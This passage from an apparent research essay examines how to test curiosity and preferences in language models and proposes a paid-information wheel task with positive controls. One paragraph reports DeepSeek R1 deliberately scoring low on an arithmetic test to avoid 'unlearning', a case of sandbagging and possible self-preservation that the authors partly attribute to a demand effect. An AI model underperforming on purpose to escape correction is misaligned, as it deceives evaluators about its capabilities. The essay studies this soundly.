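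A second language model read the agents' reasoning after each sighting of the solution and found no case where they suspected a trap. In half of the cases where gpt-oss-120b failed to use the solution on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent never mentioned it. In another 45%, the agent mentioned the solution but made no plan to use it, and in 5% it said it preferred its own approach. Written reasoning may leave out some causes of a model's behaviour, but these results make it less likely that the agents were avoiding something they saw as cheating.

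Another possible explanation was that the models could not use the file. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of attempts, compared with 37% under the standard prompt. The standard prompt already told it to investigate every file it discovered, and with a plainer prompt the rate was 23%.

The 95% result shows that the model can open the file and that the measure detects when it does. Because the model was following an order, this is a positive control for ability but not for curiosity. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of extra training intended to make models respond to unexpected finds, but none raised the rate. If one had worked, they could have compared a model trained to have this tendency with the others. The models that Ye and colleagues trained to explore might be usable for that comparison.

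### A null result with a check built in

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of desires in general, has the best example of a built-in check. It starts from the finding that language models give fairly coherent answers when asked repeatedly which of two outcomes they prefer. If these preferences work like human desires, a model should write better when an outcome it prefers depends on the quality of its writing.

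The researchers first needed tasks on which models could do better by trying harder. Even a strongly worded appeal for effort made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so an incentive probably wouldn't have either. They chose persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Seven models wrote as if for a competition, and at stake was an outcome from the top or bottom third of the model's own preferences. Three language models judged each pair of texts, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

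No model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when offered an outcome it preferred. Urging the models to take the greatest possible care improved the writing on all four. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the text, such as length and the use of rare words. When the prompt urged effort, 88.1% of these features moved in the direction the judges favoured. When it offered a preferred outcome, 52.5% did, about what chance would produce.

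Without the effect of urging, the null result could have meant that the models were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't see any difference. But the effect shows only that the measure can change, not that it tracks what a model wants, because a model can follow an instruction to "try harder" without wanting anything.

Harmful outcomes are a closer check, because the researchers put them in the same place in the prompt as the preferred ones. The models wrote worse when the outcome was something like research on bioweapons, so the outcome at stake could affect their writing. But safety training might explain this without any desire. A complete positive control would be a model trained to want a particular outcome with a known strength. If that model wrote better when the outcome was at stake, the null result for ordinary models would be much stronger evidence.

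The result may also be specific to writing quality. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. The researchers stopped each run after 300 turns, and 106 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 850 runs reached that limit, so the model's average run lengths understate how long it would have continued in some conditions. Researchers should likewise measure curiosity in more than one way before concluding that a model lacks it.

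### Prices on useful information

Researchers have tested how language models handle information that they must give something up to get, but in tasks where the information helps. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing between sources of information that differ in price and usefulness. In the version of Battleship used in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, one player has to balance asking questions against taking shots. A model with no curiosity could do well on either task by seeking information whenever the benefit outweighed what it gave up.

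These tasks can test whether a model is competent at seeking information. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates choosing what evidence to collect from drawing conclusions from it. Longer reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence. A model that declines to buy information may therefore be poor at judging what an observation would reveal, even if it reasons well about observations it already has.

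The Horizon Task, an experiment used with people and described in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), comes close to being a paid-information test. Participants make four prescribed plays on two slot machines and then choose freely either once or six times. When they have only one free choice, nothing they learn from it can help them later. A participant who then picks the machine they know less about, even though it has paid less so far, may be giving up reward out of curiosity or may hope that the machine is really the better one. The task cannot distinguish these motives because the information comes with a gamble, so a cleaner test would sell the information separately.

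### One task for both kinds of subject

The following task is a proposal with calculated predictions. It is a version of design B, in which the subject can give up points to see a result that would otherwise stay hidden. On each trial, a hidden wheel stops on violet or amber. The subject has 10 points and chooses between two panels. One deducts 0, 1, 2 or 4 points and shows the colour, and the other deducts nothing and shows a grey square. The colour never affects the subject's points.

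The simple agent receives the chance of violet and the price as numbers, such as 0.5 and 2, with a code for which panel is on the left. The language model receives the same facts in a short paragraph. Suppose the simple agent has a bonus of 3 points for each bit of information about the current wheel:

| Chance of violet | Information in the result | Most the curious agent should pay | Prices at which it should buy |
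|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 3 points | 0, 1 and 2 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 1.41 points | 0 and 1 |
| 100% | None | Nothing | None (indifferent at 0) |

The matched agent without the curiosity bonus should never pay to see where a wheel stops. One wheel serves as a control because it always stops on violet. Seeing it stop reveals nothing, so a subject that pays to see it cannot be paying for information.

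Three probabilities, four prices and two positions for the panels make 24 different offers. With 20 repeats of each, every subject makes 480 choices. The language model should start each trial with an empty context, so that nothing it learns carries over to the next. The trial must continue after the choice, because if the program records the purchase and closes the session, the model never sees the colour it bought. The colour has to appear in the text, and the model has to take at least one more step afterwards, such as confirming that it is ready to finish.

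The proposed language models with a planted preference should do the same task. If the simple agents buy as predicted and these models do not, the experimenter should suspect that the wording is at fault or that the planted preference did not carry over to the new task. The experimenter should also ask the models, in separate sessions, which panel shows the colour, what it costs and whether the colour affects their points. If a model gets these questions wrong, its refusal to buy is only weak evidence that it lacks the preference.

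### What the model already knows

Even with the same odds and prices, the two kinds of subject differ in what they already know. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that designers of curious agents usually assume the agent begins with no knowledge, whereas a language model begins with a vast amount. It has probably read about lotteries, curiosity and psychology experiments, so even an ordinary word like "reveal" may already make one panel more attractive.

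*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meanings of options' names bias how models explore when they choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. A test can control for this bias by giving the panels meaningless names and swapping the names between trials, which shows whether purchases follow a name or the information.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that when an experimenter raises one variable in a prompt, the model may infer that related things have changed. For example, it might take a price of 4 points as a sign that the panel shows something important. The simple agent cannot make this mistake unless it learned to in training. The experimenter can tell the model that a random draw set the price, then check whether it buys more as the price of the certain wheel rises. The paper also warns that commercial models can be updated without notice, so all 480 choices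 should come from a single fixed version.

A model may also pay to see the colour because it has read that people do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests a control for this. Researchers told ChatGPT and Qwen models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and varied which one people supposedly preferred. In the wheel task, some copies of the model could be told that visitors usually pay to see the colour, and others that visitors usually prefer the grey square. If a model's purchases follow these statements, it is probably copying what it believes people do.

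### Instructions and guesses about the experimenter

Unlike the simple agent, a language model has to infer its goal from the prompt. An instruction to earn as many points as possible could override any curiosity, but a model given no goal has little reason to save points. The experimenter should therefore use several instructions, including one that lets the model spend its points as it likes. The experimenter should also test the models with planted preferences under each instruction, because an instruction that suppresses a planted preference could also hide a natural one.

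It would help to tell an ordinary model to treat each bit as worth 3 points, because the correct pattern of purchases is then known. For the even wheel, the model should buy at 1 and 2 points but not at 4. Like the order to run the solution file, this instruction checks ability. A model that fails to follow it probably cannot make the trade, whatever its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the matching baseline, a control condition that specifies no preference for the model to follow.

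Models also respond to what the experimenter appears to want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Gerson and Aditya, two AI safety researchers, studied an apparent case of self-preservation. The model DeepSeek R1 was given a document stating that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, it would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score close to 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it had interpreted the user as wanting a low score. The rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2% in two rewritten versions that made the user's intention clearer. Both versions also presented the passage about consequences as not meant for the model, so they may have reduced any self-preservation motive as well as the misunderstanding.

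A model offered useless information for points might also respond to what it thinks is being tested. It might buy because it recognises a curiosity test, or refuse because it thinks the experimenter is testing whether it wastes points. To measure these demand effects, the experimenter can hint to one group of copies of the model that buying is expected and to another that refusing is. If the first group buys on 60% of trials and the second on 20%, purchases under a neutral prompt could easily reflect a guess about the test. If both groups buy on about 40%, demand effects are a less likely explanation.

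Gerson and Aditya also recommend realistic settings that do not nudge the model towards the behaviour under study. The wheel could be replaced with a delivery job. Once a parcel had arrived, the model could pay for a report on which of two routes the parcel took, although nobody would need that information. The probabilities and prices would stay the same, so the simple agent's numbers would not have to change.

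### Whether a point costs the model anything

Points are part of the reward that shaped the simple agent's policy, but for a language model they may be only a word in the prompt. If losing points makes no difference to the model, giving up 2 points for information shows only that it prefers to have information when it loses nothing by getting it. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may be doing what players normally do in a points game.

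A promised reward can influence a model's choices even if nobody pays it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) let five models choose between two tasks and told them that one would earn $1,000. The models became much more likely to choose that task, and a threat of punishment had a similar effect. Promises and threats had mixed effects on the models' performance. These results do not show that giving up a promised reward is a loss for a model, as giving up water is for a thirsty monkey.

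The first control offers the model a choice between 10 points and 9, with nothing to learn from either option. If the model does not reliably take the 10, it is not treating points as something to keep, so the points it spends on information cannot measure a sacrifice. Passing this check does not prove that the model values points, because it may pick the larger number out of habit.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) varies both whether the prompt offers money and whether it gives the model a human persona. A similar design could help identify role-play in the wheel task, where the experimenter could vary the price with and without the persona. If the model responds to prices only with the persona, it is probably imitating how a person treats money.

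The experimenter can also attach consequences to the points. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), the prompt tells the model that its final number of tokens determines how many extra GPU cores the recipient gets, how strongly its future answers are steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person receives, at 10 dollars per token. The prompt gives no rate for GPU cores or steering, so a curiosity version would need to add one to establish how much the model gives up when it spends tokens. The experimenter should also deliver the consequences described in the prompt, because otherwise they are fictional.

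The test would depend less on promises if the model gave up attempts at a task instead of points in a prompt. Suppose a model gets five attempts at a puzzle and can give up one to see the wheel, which has nothing to do with the puzzle. If earlier runs show that it solves 60% of puzzles with five attempts and 55% with four, each look lowers its success rate by 5 percentage points. A simple agent can face the same choice. Developers often train language models by rewarding success at tasks, so losing an attempt is closer to the simple agent's loss of reward than losing points is. The model may not know how much an extra attempt improves its chances, so the prompt should state both success rates.
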